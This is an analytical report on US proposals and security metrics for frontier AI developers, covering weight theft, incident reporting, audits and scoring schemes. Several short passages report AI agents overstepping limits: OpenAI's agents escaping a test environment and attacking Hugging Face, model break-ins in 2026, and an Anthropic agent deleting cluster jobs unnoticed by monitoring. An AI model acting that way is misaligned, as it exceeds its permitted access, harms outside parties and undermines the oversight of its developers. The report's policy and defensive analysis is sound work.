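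The proposal did not include the questionnaire. But an agency that writes one set of questions for every company can ask each how many employees are able to copy the weights, then compare the answers. Later state laws did not give regulators such a comparison. Under the proposal, the answers would have been confidential, so the public would not have seen them.

The legal basis was President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which told the department to collect this information under the Defense Production Act of 1950. The act lets the government survey industries that matter to national defence. Wilfully refusing to answer carries a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is too small to matter to a frontier developer, but its executives would probably take the prison term seriously.

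Critics objected that Congress had written the Act to keep the country supplied in emergencies, and that a standing survey of software research went beyond that purpose. The bureau asked for comments on how often companies should report, which thresholds should apply, and how it should collect and store the answers. Storage was a serious problem because a single file describing the defences of every leading American developer would be very useful to a foreign intelligence service. The government would have had to protect it about as well as the companies protect their model weights.

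President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau had issued a final rule. The later proposals mostly rely on legislation, which a new president cannot revoke alone.

### Public frameworks in place of a questionnaire

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, argued for making more of this information public. It drew partly on the history of tobacco and fossil fuels, where companies held evidence of harm that outsiders lacked, which led to worse policy. The report took from these cases the principle of "trust but verify", under which developers should disclose their safety and security practices and third parties should be able to check them. It also recommended requiring developers to report incidents and letting users report them voluntarily.

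The comparison with tobacco fits reporting on harms better than reporting on security. Cigarette companies' research on cancer was useful to the public, but a precise account of how a developer guards its model weights is also useful to thieves. This weakens the case for publishing everything, but not the case for reporting to a regulator.

Anthropic proposed a lighter version in July 2025, in a transparency framework for federal or state law. It would cover only the largest developers, with suggested thresholds of about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion in annual spending on research and capital. Each developer would publish a "secure development framework" explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, certify that it was following the framework, and publish a summary of its tests with each new model. Lying about compliance would be illegal, so existing whistleblower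 protections would also apply.

Anthropic opposed more detailed rules, arguing that evaluation methods go out of date within months. This is a fair point about tests of what a model can do, but it is less persuasive for security, where some basic questions stay relevant for years. A regulator could have asked in 2020 how many people can copy a model's weights, and could ask the same question in 2030. Under Anthropic's scheme, the main check on the framework would have been self-attestation, and readers would have had the same difficulty comparing developers that they now have under SB 53.

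### RAND's four options

Mitch and colleagues start from a security standard and treat reports as one way of enforcing it. Under their strictest design, SAFE-AI (Securing Advanced Frontier Environment—AI), Congress would create an AI Safety and Security Institute inside the Commerce Department, with authority over every developer of high-risk general-purpose models.

A developer would first register its model and assess its own security. The institute would assign a tier based on risk, and the developer would submit a security plan. Officials would review the plan, inspect the site, and approve the plan if it was good enough. Once approved, the developer would face regular audits, report incidents, and submit quarterly risk reports. Government testers would also run penetration tests, in which they try to break in. The goals would include protection against attacks by nation states.

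The break-in tests matter most for standardisation because they can reveal differences in security that written plans do not show. Two companies may have nearly identical plans, yet the same team, given a month to attack each, may reach the weights of only one. Results would be comparable only if the testers had similar time, access and skill in each case, so the institute would need a fixed test procedure.

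SAFE-AI also includes escalating consequences. A developer that fell short would start with a plan to correct the problem, then face penalties that increase with the severity of the failure. The institute could suspend the developer's operations or announce publicly that it was not complying. The regulator would therefore have options between a trivial fine and a shutdown for small lapses.

The other three options depend on developers' consent. Under the second, the government would extend FedRAMP, which already vets cloud services for federal agencies, to AI developers and buy AI only from those it had authorised. Under the third, an industry consortium would set standards and certify member companies after outside assessors had audited them. Both would still require incident reports, regular scans for weaknesses and periodic audits. Under the fourth, the government would help write standards,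 share intelligence about threats, and give developers access to its penetration testers and staff vetting, without any compliance regime.

The table gives the RAND team's ratings. A "high" in the last column means a light burden on industry.

| Option | Who would be bound | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Minimises burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards (SAFE-AI) | All developers of high-risk models | High | High | Low |
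| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that choose to sell to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry-led certification | Companies that choose to join | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | Low | Low | High |

These ratings are judgements informed by interviews and by case studies of seven American security regimes. Nobody has tried any of the four on AI developers. The rating for federal authorisation seems the least reliable, because it depends on how much a developer wants government business. A company with $30 billion in commercial revenue and $300 million in federal contracts could give up the contracts, about 1% of its revenue, if the standard became expensive to meet. Mitch and colleagues similarly say that strict requirements could deter companies from taking part.

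The paper doesn't recommend one option for everybody. It suggests that strict standards enforced by government may be justified if frontier AI could eventually cause catastrophic harm, and that something lighter may be justified on a more measured view of the risk. The case for SAFE-AI, like the case for compulsion in general, thus depends on how much loss a theft would impose on others, which is unknown.

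### The FRONTIER Act and whom it covers

The most detailed proposal in Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9925. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Reps. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that the two representatives split up the draft because it would have gone to as many as eight committees. They introduced the part on frontier safety on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach of Hugging Face.

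The bill creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive the reports and sorts developers into three tiers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, regardless of revenue. A large frontier developer has had revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. For a very large frontier developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

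Counting spending as well as revenue covers companies that the state laws miss. A developer with $60 million in revenue that had spent $2 billion on AI would be large under this bill but well below the states' $500 million revenue threshold. The revenue test still leaves a gap, because a company that had raised and spent $5 billion without selling anything would stay in the lowest tier. It would have to publish a report on each model it released and report each serious incident, so if it released no models, it would only have to report serious incidents.

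The Under Secretary can raise the thresholds by regulation but cannot lower them. If developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power, the law could stop covering some of those developers, and Congress would have to amend it to cover them again.

### Incidents that count without harm

The bill's definition of a critical safety incident resembles the one in the state laws but omits a few words. Unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights counts even if nobody is hurt, as does loss of control over a model. A model deceiving its developer still counts only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The remaining trigger is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.

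Under this definition, if a foreign service copied weights in January, the developer would have to report it in January, or whenever the developer found out. The deadline is 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, as in Illinois, and the bill keeps the states' 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

The bill would often cover breaches by a model too. OpenAI's agents left their test environment and attacked another company, which is loss of control on any ordinary reading. The bill excludes evaluations only from the deception trigger, so OpenAI could not easily have claimed an exemption because it was running a test. If OpenAI's reasonable belief that an incident had occurred dates from 20 July, its report would have been due on 23 July. Neither the 2023 intrusion into OpenAI nor the April 2026 key theft would clearly qualify, because neither gave the attackers access to model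 weights.

The bill never defines loss of control, and lawyers could disagree about whether the term covers an agent that ignores an instruction for ten seconds before its developer stops it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises this objection to a separate plan for federal oversight. It argues that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control and several other dangers, and that the plan leaves a government centre to develop them later with the companies it would measure. It also notes that four years after Congress passed a cyber reporting law for critical infrastructure, the definition of a reportable incident was still not settled.

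The trigger for weights has a different problem, which is that it sets no minimum severity. If an engineer opens a file of weights without the right approval and closes it a minute later, that is unauthorised access. A company with thousands of employees might have many such events, and a regulator who received reports of them all could miss the important one. A rule that distinguished employees from outsiders, or opening from copying, would reduce the number of reports, and the Under Secretary might be able to make these distinctions in guidance.

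The incident report would be short, with roughly the same items as California's form. The Under Secretary may require more by regulation and may prescribe formats for every report under the bill, but does not have to create a standard form. The bill's ban on knowingly false statements covers only the public reports on new models, so lying in an incident report would have to be punished under the general federal law against false statements to the government.

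### Frameworks, registration and audits

Large developers must publish a framework that covers how they secure nonpublic weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. This wording is as narrow as California's. A new provision requires the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them every year, so a developer could no longer satisfy the law by describing whatever it already does. The text lists no security metrics, but a minimum requirement could include one, such as a limit on the number of people who can copy weights or a deadline for detecting an intruder.

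As under the state laws, large developers must also send a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

Large developers must also register. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, much like the one New York and Illinois require. The penalty for operating without one is $10,000 a day. The public registry would list only the companies that have filed, so readers could see who has to report but not how secure those companies are.

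The bill then requires two kinds of outside check. Each year a large developer must hire an auditor to determine whether it has substantially complied with its own framework. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days. The bill is unclear about which version officials receive. One clause gives the Under Secretary the redacted report, while another requires an unredacted copy of anything a developer publishes with redactions.

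Very large developers must also retain an independent verification organisation, an assessor licensed by the Under Secretary. At least every six months, the assessor judges whether the company's promises are adequate, whereas the auditor checks whether the company kept them. The assessor sends its findings to the government and the company at the same time. The developer then has 14 days to say what it will fix, and the assessor has another seven days to judge whether that is enough. The developer must send the Under Secretary a report, including that judgement, within 30 days of receiving the assessment. If an assessor finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

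The standard for adequacy is unusual because it accepts mitigation if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A very useful model could therefore pass with weaker protection than a less useful one, even though a thief would probably prefer to steal the more useful model. Applying the standard also requires estimating both benefit and risk, and two competent assessors could easily differ by a factor of ten on either.

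The reports are also harder to compare because each organisation proposes its own "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" when it applies for a licence. The Under Secretary must approve these and set minimum requirements for assessments, but the bill does not require every assessor to use the same measures. If one assessor counts the people with access to weights and another measures how long intruders go unnoticed, their reports can't be ranked against each other.

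The Attorney General could seek up to $1 million per violation from any frontier developer, and each day would count as a separate violation. Filing an incident report 30 days late could cost up to $30 million, compared with $1 million in California. As under the state laws, a developer would be liable for breaking its own framework, which gives developers a reason to make vague promises unless the minimum requirements are precise.

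A *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes a stronger emergency power. The Secretary could suspend all use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, including use inside the company, for 45 days provisionally and for 90 days under a final order. A company that defied an order would face penalties of up to $10 million a day. The summary lists no protection for whistleblowers. Employees could still report incidents, since the channel is open to the public, but one in Aschenbrenner's position would gain no new defence against dismissal.

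### Where the bill stood in December 2026

The bill had not become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* records that it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and, for some provisions, to the Science Committee. Obernolte told an industry conference in September that he hoped for a November hearing, as Saxena reported. Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections, which gave Trahan less reason to settle for the July compromise.

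Much of that compromise concerned state law. The July version would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The summary from Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as the targets, although the word "new" might suggest that existing laws would survive. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would override only weaker state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It would also expand independent verification and let officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards, as Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports.

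The full text of the revision was still unpublished at the end of November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. According to the same Politico report, the new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

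Any bill that has not passed lapses when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 and would have to be reintroduced. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's forecast, describes support in both parties for binding rules on frontier developers but predicts that divided government will make their scope and timing uncertain. The White House has already opposed one state bill, Utah's HB 286, which would have required incident reports within 15 days. The bill died in the state senate after the administration called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

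### A rival bill and a voluntary form

Rep. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. It would require companies to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the department could order a company to slow or shut down its system. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing, and only systems that a company offers to others. The bill was introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach of Hugging Face, but it probably would not have required a report of that breach, which began in a test and involved an unreleased model.

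The closest thing to a standard form already in use is a voluntary questionnaire for AI developers, launched in February 2025 by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It is based on a code of conduct that the G7 governments had agreed. One of its seven parts covers risk management and information security, and another covers governance and incident management. The OECD publishes the developers' answers, so readers can find each company's account of its security under the same heading. But the answers are in prose and don't give the same figures for each company.

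The table sets out the main proposals by what they would demand.

| Proposal | Who reports | What, and how often | To whom | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce rule, 2024 | US companies training above 10^26 operations; owners of very large clusters | Answers on training, protection of weights and red-team results, quarterly | Commerce Department | Up to $10,000 or a year in prison for wilful refusal |
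| Anthropic's framework, 2025 | The largest developers | Framework with self-attestation; test summary with each model | The public | Legal liability for false statements |
| RAND's SAFE-AI, 2025 | Developers of high-risk models | Security plan; quarterly risk reports; incident reports | New institute in the Commerce Department | Correction plans, rising penalties, suspension, public disclosure |
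| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Developers above 10^26 operations, in three tiers | Framework; quarterly risk summary; incidents within 72 hours; audits | Under Secretary of Commerce, with redacted versions for the public | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| AI Kill Switch Act, 2026 | Operators of systems that cost over $100 million to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year | Incidents within 15 days | Department of Homeland Security | Up to $2 million a day; $20 million for defying an emergency order |

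### Cost, small companies and China

The paperwork itself takes little time. The Commerce Department expected no more than 15 companies to fall under its 2024 rule and estimated the total work at about 5,000 hours a year. That is some 330 hours per company, or about two months of one person's time. The FRONTIER Act would cost more because it requires audits and assessments. The smallest company in the large tier must have spent an average of $333 million a year on AI. If the audits and assessments came to $10 million a year, they would add about 3% to that company's spending and 0.3% to that of the smallest very large developer.

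The industry's best-known figure is far bigger and comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, which estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast points out that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the association expects from faster AI adoption, calculated using the association's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws on every subject, 131 of which passed in 2025 alone, so it is almost no help in estimating the cost of a security report.

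The cost objection is stronger when applied to the security measures that reporting might lead to. A standard meant to stop nation states would probably require isolated networks and tighter access, which slow research. Mitch and colleagues expect SAFE-AI to impose the heaviest burden of their four options, because its mandates are strict and cover every developer of high-risk models. A duty only to report would avoid most of this burden, but it might change little because it wouldn't require developers to strengthen their security.

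The usual response to concerns about small companies is to scale the duties to size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* reports that the FRONTIER Act's requirements vary with the size of the developer, and a start-up that builds products on another developer's model would have no duties under its reporting sections. Mitch and colleagues likewise found proportionality to be a guiding principle of the regimes they studied. The FRONTIER Act applies proportionality to duties but not to fines. A frontier developer with no revenue could be fined the same $1 million a day as OpenAI for a late incident report, whereas the state laws fine only large developers for late reports.

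People often conflate two objections about China. In a statement reported in FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, Rep. Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, warned that the US could regulate itself into falling behind China through fifty different state laws. That is an argument for one national rule, and she supports a bill that contains one. The other objection is that any binding rule slows American developers while their Chinese competitors continue at full speed. It has some force against strict standards, since a delay of several months could matter in a close race.

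Theft also reduces a country's lead, and much faster than a slowdown in research does. If American developers are a year ahead and a rival copies their best model weights, the developers immediately lose most of that lead. Security rules that slowed research by a month would be worth having if they cut the chance of such a theft by more than about eight percentage points. Nobody knows whether any proposed rule would do that, and a report alone almost certainly would not. Even so, competition with China can be a reason for stronger security as well as a reason against it.

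## How security is turned into metrics

Most laws and bills on frontier AI leave regulators, assessors or developers to decide what to measure. Other fields chose their metrics years ago. US defence contractors report a security score, inspectors rate federal agencies on a five-level scale, and nuclear plants submit performance indicators every quarter.

Figures can be compared only if companies count the same things. If one company counts only its employees' accounts and another also counts those of contractors, software and AI agents, their figures for secure login will differ even if their security is identical.

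### Five kinds of measure

The simplest metrics measure how much of a company a control covers, such as the share of laptops with encrypted disks. Coverage data is easy to collect, and an outsider can check it by inspecting a random sample of machines. But if 99% of 10,000 accounts have strong login protection, an attacker can still try the other 100. The percentage doesn't show whether any of those 100 can reach the model weights, or whether the control works on the accounts that have it.

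Other measures record speed, such as how long a company takes to install a fix for a known flaw or to notice an intruder. Patching time is fairly reliable because the release date of a fix is public, but detection time is less reliable because it covers only the intruders somebody noticed. A company that notices eight intruders after two days each and never notices two others will report an average of two days.

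In an attack test, hired specialists try to break into a company's systems. A successful break-in shows that the company has a weakness, but a failed attempt may mean either that the company is secure or that the testers lacked time or skill. A team with a 50% chance of success on each attempt would still fail four times in a row about 6% of the time, so a company with poor security could pass every quarterly test in a year.

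Incident counts, which seem the most direct measure, depend on how hard a company looks for incidents, so better monitoring can raise the count. Maturity ratings grade how well an organisation manages its security, on a scale from improvised to constantly reviewed. They capture things that are hard to count, such as whether anyone acts on alerts. But they depend on the rater's judgement, and a well-run process can still protect the wrong systems.

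### The Defense Department's 110-point score

Companies that handle sensitive but unclassified defence information must meet 110 security requirements written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Department of Defense's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020) turns these into a score. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses points for each requirement it doesn't meet:

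score = 110 − (sum of the weights of all unmet requirements)

A requirement is worth 5 points if ignoring it could lead to significant exploitation of the network or exfiltration of data, 3 if the effect would be specific and confined, and 1 if it would be limited or indirect. A contractor that doesn't control removable media such as USB drives (5 points), doesn't encrypt data on mobile devices (3), and lets people reuse old account names too soon (1) would score 110 − 9 = 101.

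Scores can be negative. eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, the online text of a federal rule that uses the same weights, lists 42 requirements that each deduct 5 points if unmet and 14 that deduct 3. Two more deduct up to 5 points each but allow partial credit, and another 51 deduct 1 point each. The last requirement, a written security plan, has no weight because an assessment can't go ahead without one. The deductions add up to 210 + 42 + 10 + 51 = 313, so the lowest possible score is 110 − 313 = −203. This matches the range in *CMMC Alignment NIST Standards*, a briefing from the Defense Department's chief information officer.

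The same briefing gives a minimum passing score of 88, which is 80% of the maximum. A contractor must also fully meet the critical requirements, so it can't make up for failing one of them by doing well on minor ones.

Unfinished work earns partial credit only for encryption and for multi-factor login, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password. The Department of Defense gives the example of a contractor that has rolled out multi-factor login to 75% of its target, which counts as not implemented. However, a contractor can still score 110 with known gaps. A requirement with a "temporary deficiency" gets full credit if the contractor has a plan and is making progress, and there is no standard limit on how long "temporary" can last. Permanent exceptions, such as an old machine that can't run modern software, also count as met if the security plan describes them.

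The confidence label attached to each score may be the most useful idea here for AI developers. A contractor's self-assessment gets "Low" confidence. The label rises to "Medium" if trained department staff review the written plan, and to "High" only after they have examined evidence or watched demonstrations. The label matters because outside assessors have contradicted some contractors' own scores.

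### The five-level rating of federal agencies

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) requires an independent evaluation of each federal agency's security every year. The agency's inspector general, who is independent of its management, usually does the evaluation or hires an auditor to do it. The *FY 2025 Inspector General FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025), published by CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, provides the questions and rating scale for the evaluation.

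At Level 1, "ad hoc", an agency's staff improvise. At Level 2, "defined", the agency has written policies but doesn't follow them consistently. At Level 3, "consistently implemented", it follows the policies but lacks good measures of whether they work. At Level 4, "managed and measurable", it collects those measures and acts on them. At Level 5, "optimized", it keeps adjusting to new threats. The White House budget office regards Level 4 as effective security.

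For 2025 the inspectors rated 20 core metrics, which they assess every year, and five supplemental ones. They average the ratings within each of six functions, such as protecting systems or detecting intruders, and then average the six results. The guidance includes a fictional agency with core averages of 2.0, 3.6, 4.0, 3.0, 4.0 and 3.4, which give an overall figure of about 3.3. Another example correctly averages two functions at Level 3 and three at Level 4 to get 3.60, but it leaves out the sixth function, which the same edition added.

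The order of averaging also affects the score. The inspector general's office at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD OIG) reported a score of 2.67 on the five supplemental metrics. Five whole-number ratings can't average 2.67, because their average must be a multiple of 0.2. The office presumably averaged the ratings within each function first and then across functions, which would give a function with one metric as much weight as a function with three.

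Inspectors can also depart from the average. In the guidance's example of a fictional agency, a function at 3.6 is rated "effective" and one at 3.4 "not effective", though both are below Level 4. AbilityOne Commission OIG's *Evaluation of the Commission's FY 2025 FISMA* rated a small agency at Level 3 and still judged its security effective. This can be sensible, because a small agency with little to steal may not need Level 4, but two agencies with the same score can then get different verdicts.

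Agencies' ratings for 2025 varied widely. OPM OIG (2025) placed the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human-resources agency, at Level 2, while HUD was at Level 3. The Environmental Protection Agency reached Level 4 overall and on 19 of 25 metrics, but EPA OIG found deficiencies in its data loss prevention, the controls that stop data from leaving a network. An AI developer with the same profile could be rated "effective" despite weak controls against the theft of its model weights. FedScoop reported that the Small Business Administration received the top level for incident response but fell below the baseline in the other nine areas.

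The government has been testing a formula that gives more weight to basics such as knowing what equipment and software an agency has:

weighted rating = (2 × average of foundational metrics + average of remaining core metrics) ÷ 3

Suppose an agency averages 2.5 on the eight foundational metrics and 4.0 on the other 16 core metrics. A plain average of all 24 is 3.5, but the weighted rating counts the foundational average twice, which gives (2 × 2.5 + 4.0) ÷ 3 = 3.0. Each foundational metric has four times the influence of any other core metric, because the foundational average counts double and there are half as many foundational metrics.

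Ratings have improved slowly. GAO, the audit office of Congress, reported that seven of 23 large civilian agencies had effective programmes in 2020. The share stayed between 22% and 30% from 2017 to 2020. Later GAO figures in FEDweek's *GAO Calls FISMA Implementation ‘Mostly Ineffective’* imply five effective agencies in 2021 and eight in 2022. According to the same article, agencies and inspectors complained that some metrics were not useful. MeriTalk, a trade publication, put effectiveness at small and independent agencies about 45% higher than at large ones, perhaps because their networks are simpler.

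### Nuclear indicators that trigger inspections

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began using performance indicators in 2000 to help decide how closely to inspect each power reactor. Operators report the figures every quarter, and each figure gets a colour, from green (best) through white and yellow to red (worst).

One indicator counts unplanned scrams, which are sudden shutdowns of a running reactor:

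rate = scrams in the last four quarters × 7,000 ÷ hours the reactor ran in that time

Two scrams in 8,000 hours give a rate of 1.75 per 7,000 hours, which is green. The indicator turns white above 3, yellow above 6 and red above 25. Four scrams in the same period would give a rate of 3.5, which is white, and it would take 29 scrams to reach red.

The colours determine what the NRC does next. A plant with only green results gets the baseline inspections that every plant gets. A white result normally leads to an extra inspection to check whether the operator has found and fixed the cause. A yellow result, or several whites in the same area, leads to a broader inspection, and worse results can lead to orders or a shutdown. Inspectors' findings also get colours and count alongside the indicators. An agency that falls to Level 2 under FISMA faces no comparable automatic step.

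The physical security indicator tracks the hours guards spend standing in for broken intrusion sensors and cameras. It turns white when an index of those hours rises above 0.08. These hours are easy to count, but a plant could keep every camera working and still have guards who couldn't stop an attack. Since 2005, federal law has therefore required mock attacks on nuclear plants at least once every three years. A regulator of AI developers could likewise combine a cheap quarterly indicator with an expensive attack test every few years.

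Most indicators have been green for most of the scheme's history, which makes it hard to tell a good plant from an average one. The indicators can also miss serious danger. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, workers discovered in March 2002 that acid had eaten a large cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining. The plant's indicators had been green, but none of them measured corrosion in the lid.

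### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND study by Sella Nevo and colleagues, defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each based on a type of attacker. A developer reaches a level if it would probably stop most attempts by that type of attacker.

| Level | Attackers the developer should usually stop | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
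| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking agencies in their ordinary operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

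Such a scale has the advantage of describing the result people care about. A developer can't reach SL4 by installing many controls that a foreign intelligence service knows how to get around.

But a level is much harder to verify than a list of controls. An assessor can inspect a company's systems to see whether it encrypts its weights. To confirm SL3, the assessor has to judge whether ten professionals with $1 million and several months would fail to steal those weights. A developer could hire such a team to try, but the result would depend on who was hired. Nobody can simulate an SL5 attack, because it might cost $1 billion and use methods that states keep secret. In practice, assessors would have to check the controls that the RAND study recommends for each level and then judge whether they are enough.

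A developer's security level can also fall while its defences stay the same. If AI tools let a criminal group with $1 million do what once took a state agency $10 million, a developer at SL3 drops to SL2. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2026 make this a practical concern. Any reported level would need a date and would have to be reassessed as attackers improve.

The latest public ratings, the leaked ones from December 2026, put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Anthropic's admission that it doesn't aim to stop sophisticated insiders fits its rating fairly well, since SL3 covers at least some insiders. Under the federal authorisation scheme designed by Mitch and colleagues, SL1 to SL3 would qualify a developer only for the lowest tier, which covers material such as personnel data. Models handling law-enforcement data would need SL4, and those handling Secret or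 Top Secret data SL5.

### What developers have promised

Developers' published policies measure security in several ways. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which covers the versions in force in December 2025, Google DeepMind bases its recommended RAND security levels on what a model can do. It recommends SL2 for a model that gives significant help with weapons or cyberattacks, and SL3 for one that has substantially sped up AI research. For a model that could fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams, it recommends SL4 but adds that the whole industry would have to adopt this level.

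Anthropic's policy at the time named the attackers it meant to stop, including criminal hackers, corporate spies and state programmes using broad, untargeted methods. Microsoft promised to protect high-risk models against most cybercrime groups and insiders. Meta described who would have access to its models, such as "a small number of experts" for the most dangerous ones. Cohere mostly listed controls, and OpenAI listed areas of practice, including access management and auditing.

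The same label can mean different things. Under "Security level 2" at G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, a malicious organisation, including a state-sponsored one, would be highly unlikely to get the model weights. RAND's SL2 covers only opportunistic professionals. A regulator who recorded both as "level 2" would be treating quite different promises as equivalent.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of these policies against 65 criteria. Scores for security measures ranged from 0% for xAI and Naver to 74% for Amazon, which spent nearly three pages on details such as its encryption standards. Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 40%. The companies ranked differently on how clearly they had stated the level of security they needed to reach, with G42 scoring 90% and OpenAI 10%.

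The policies gave little evidence that the companies' measures would meet their own goals. Amazon scored highest on this, at 50%, and eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described substantial outside verification, and each scored 25% for it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored only the documents. A company with excellent security and a short policy would score badly, and xAI could raise its score by writing a better policy without changing its security.

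### Controls with no accepted standard

To find out what existing standards cover, Mitch and colleagues took the 126 security measures that the 2024 RAND study lists for SL2 to SL4. They compared these with five sets of rules and guidance, including NIST's main catalogue of controls and the payment-card industry's standard. They found no detailed standard for several important measures:

- For the weights themselves, monitoring every interaction with them, and newer protections built into hardware.
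- For a model's outputs, limits on how fast data can come out, and detection of outputs that attackers have manipulated.
- For devices, continual checks for signs of compromise on every machine with access.
- For detection, high-quality honeypots, which are decoys meant to attract intruders, and monitoring systems that most employees can't reach.
- For testing, automated and manual attempts to copy the weights out.
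- For the organisation, vetting investors for foreign influence, putting leak prevention ahead of other goals, and having four independent layers of security.

This is only the most critical part of their list, which dates from 2025. It also excludes SL5, which probably has even fewer standards. Many of the gaps exist because the techniques are new.

Without a standard, a company can truthfully report that it runs honeypots even if its only honeypot is a decoy file that nobody monitors. Mitch and colleagues want NIST to support research and pilot projects first, then write standards with the industry. They warn that NIST's usual process may be too slow for AI, but that a rushed standard could lock in a practice before anyone knows whether it works.

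### Candidate measures for AI developers

Regulators can ask for some simple numbers before a full standard exists. The table lists candidates and shows how each could improve without any gain in security.

| Measure | What to count | How the number could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | People, software accounts and AI agents that can open or copy the weights, or grant themselves that access | Several people share one account |
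| Phishing-resistant login | Share of accounts that use it, with a separate figure for accounts that can reach the weights | A weaker backup login still works |
| Outbound data limit | Maximum total rate at which data can leave the systems that hold the weights | The company leaves out some routes |
| Detection of copying | Hours from the start of a surprise test to the first alarm that somebody acts on | Staff know the test date |
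| Patching | Days to install a critical fix, including on the slowest machine | The company labels slow machines as exceptions |
| Monitoring of agents | Share of AI agents' actions recorded in logs they can't alter | Nobody reads the logs |

The first count should include AI agents because they can have as much access as an engineer. They should also have a separate row, since Anthropic's monitoring missed the agent that deleted jobs on its cluster.

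Phishing-resistant login uses something like a hardware key, which works only with the genuine website. A fake login page can capture a password but can't use the key. If 98% of a developer's 10,000 accounts have this protection, 200 don't. The company would be at much greater risk if 50 of those 200 could open the weights than if none could, so a separate figure for accounts with access to the weights is essential.

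An outbound limit slows down a thief. The time needed to copy a file is:

time in seconds = size in bytes × 8 ÷ rate in bits per second

One terabyte is 8 trillion bits. Copying it takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second, or about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second.

Twenty-two hours helps only if somebody notices the theft and cuts the connection in that time, so the limit has to be judged alongside the detection time. The limit must also apply to all routes together, because a thief with ten such connections would need just over two hours. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would cut the time on a single connection to about five and a half hours. Stolen training methods could fit in a message and get through immediately.

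Limits on outgoing data can also interfere with serving customers. If 100,000 people are using a model and each receives 200 bytes of text per second, the service needs 160 megabits per second for its answers alone. The developer would have to set a higher limit or separate the systems that store the weights from the connection that serves customers. Mitch and colleagues describe limits in both software and hardware, but they found no agreement on best practice and recommend testing the limits in pilot programmes.

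### Two developers with the same score

Suppose two fictional developers, Alder and Birch, use the Defense Department's scoring. Alder doesn't meet the two requirements for security training. Birch does, but it doesn't restrict access to authorised users or control removable media. Each of these four failures subtracts 5 points, so both developers score 100.

At Alder, 12 accounts can read the weights. At Birch, 400 can, because nobody has restricted access to the storage system. Assume that an attacker has a 0.1% chance of taking over any given account in a year, that these chances are independent, and that one account is enough. The chance that an attacker gets access to the weights is then:

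Alder: 1 − 0.999^12 ≈ 1.2%

Birch: 1 − 0.999^400 ≈ 33%

An insider at Birch could also plug in a drive and copy a terabyte in about 42 minutes, at 400 megabytes per second. Limits on network traffic would not slow the copying.

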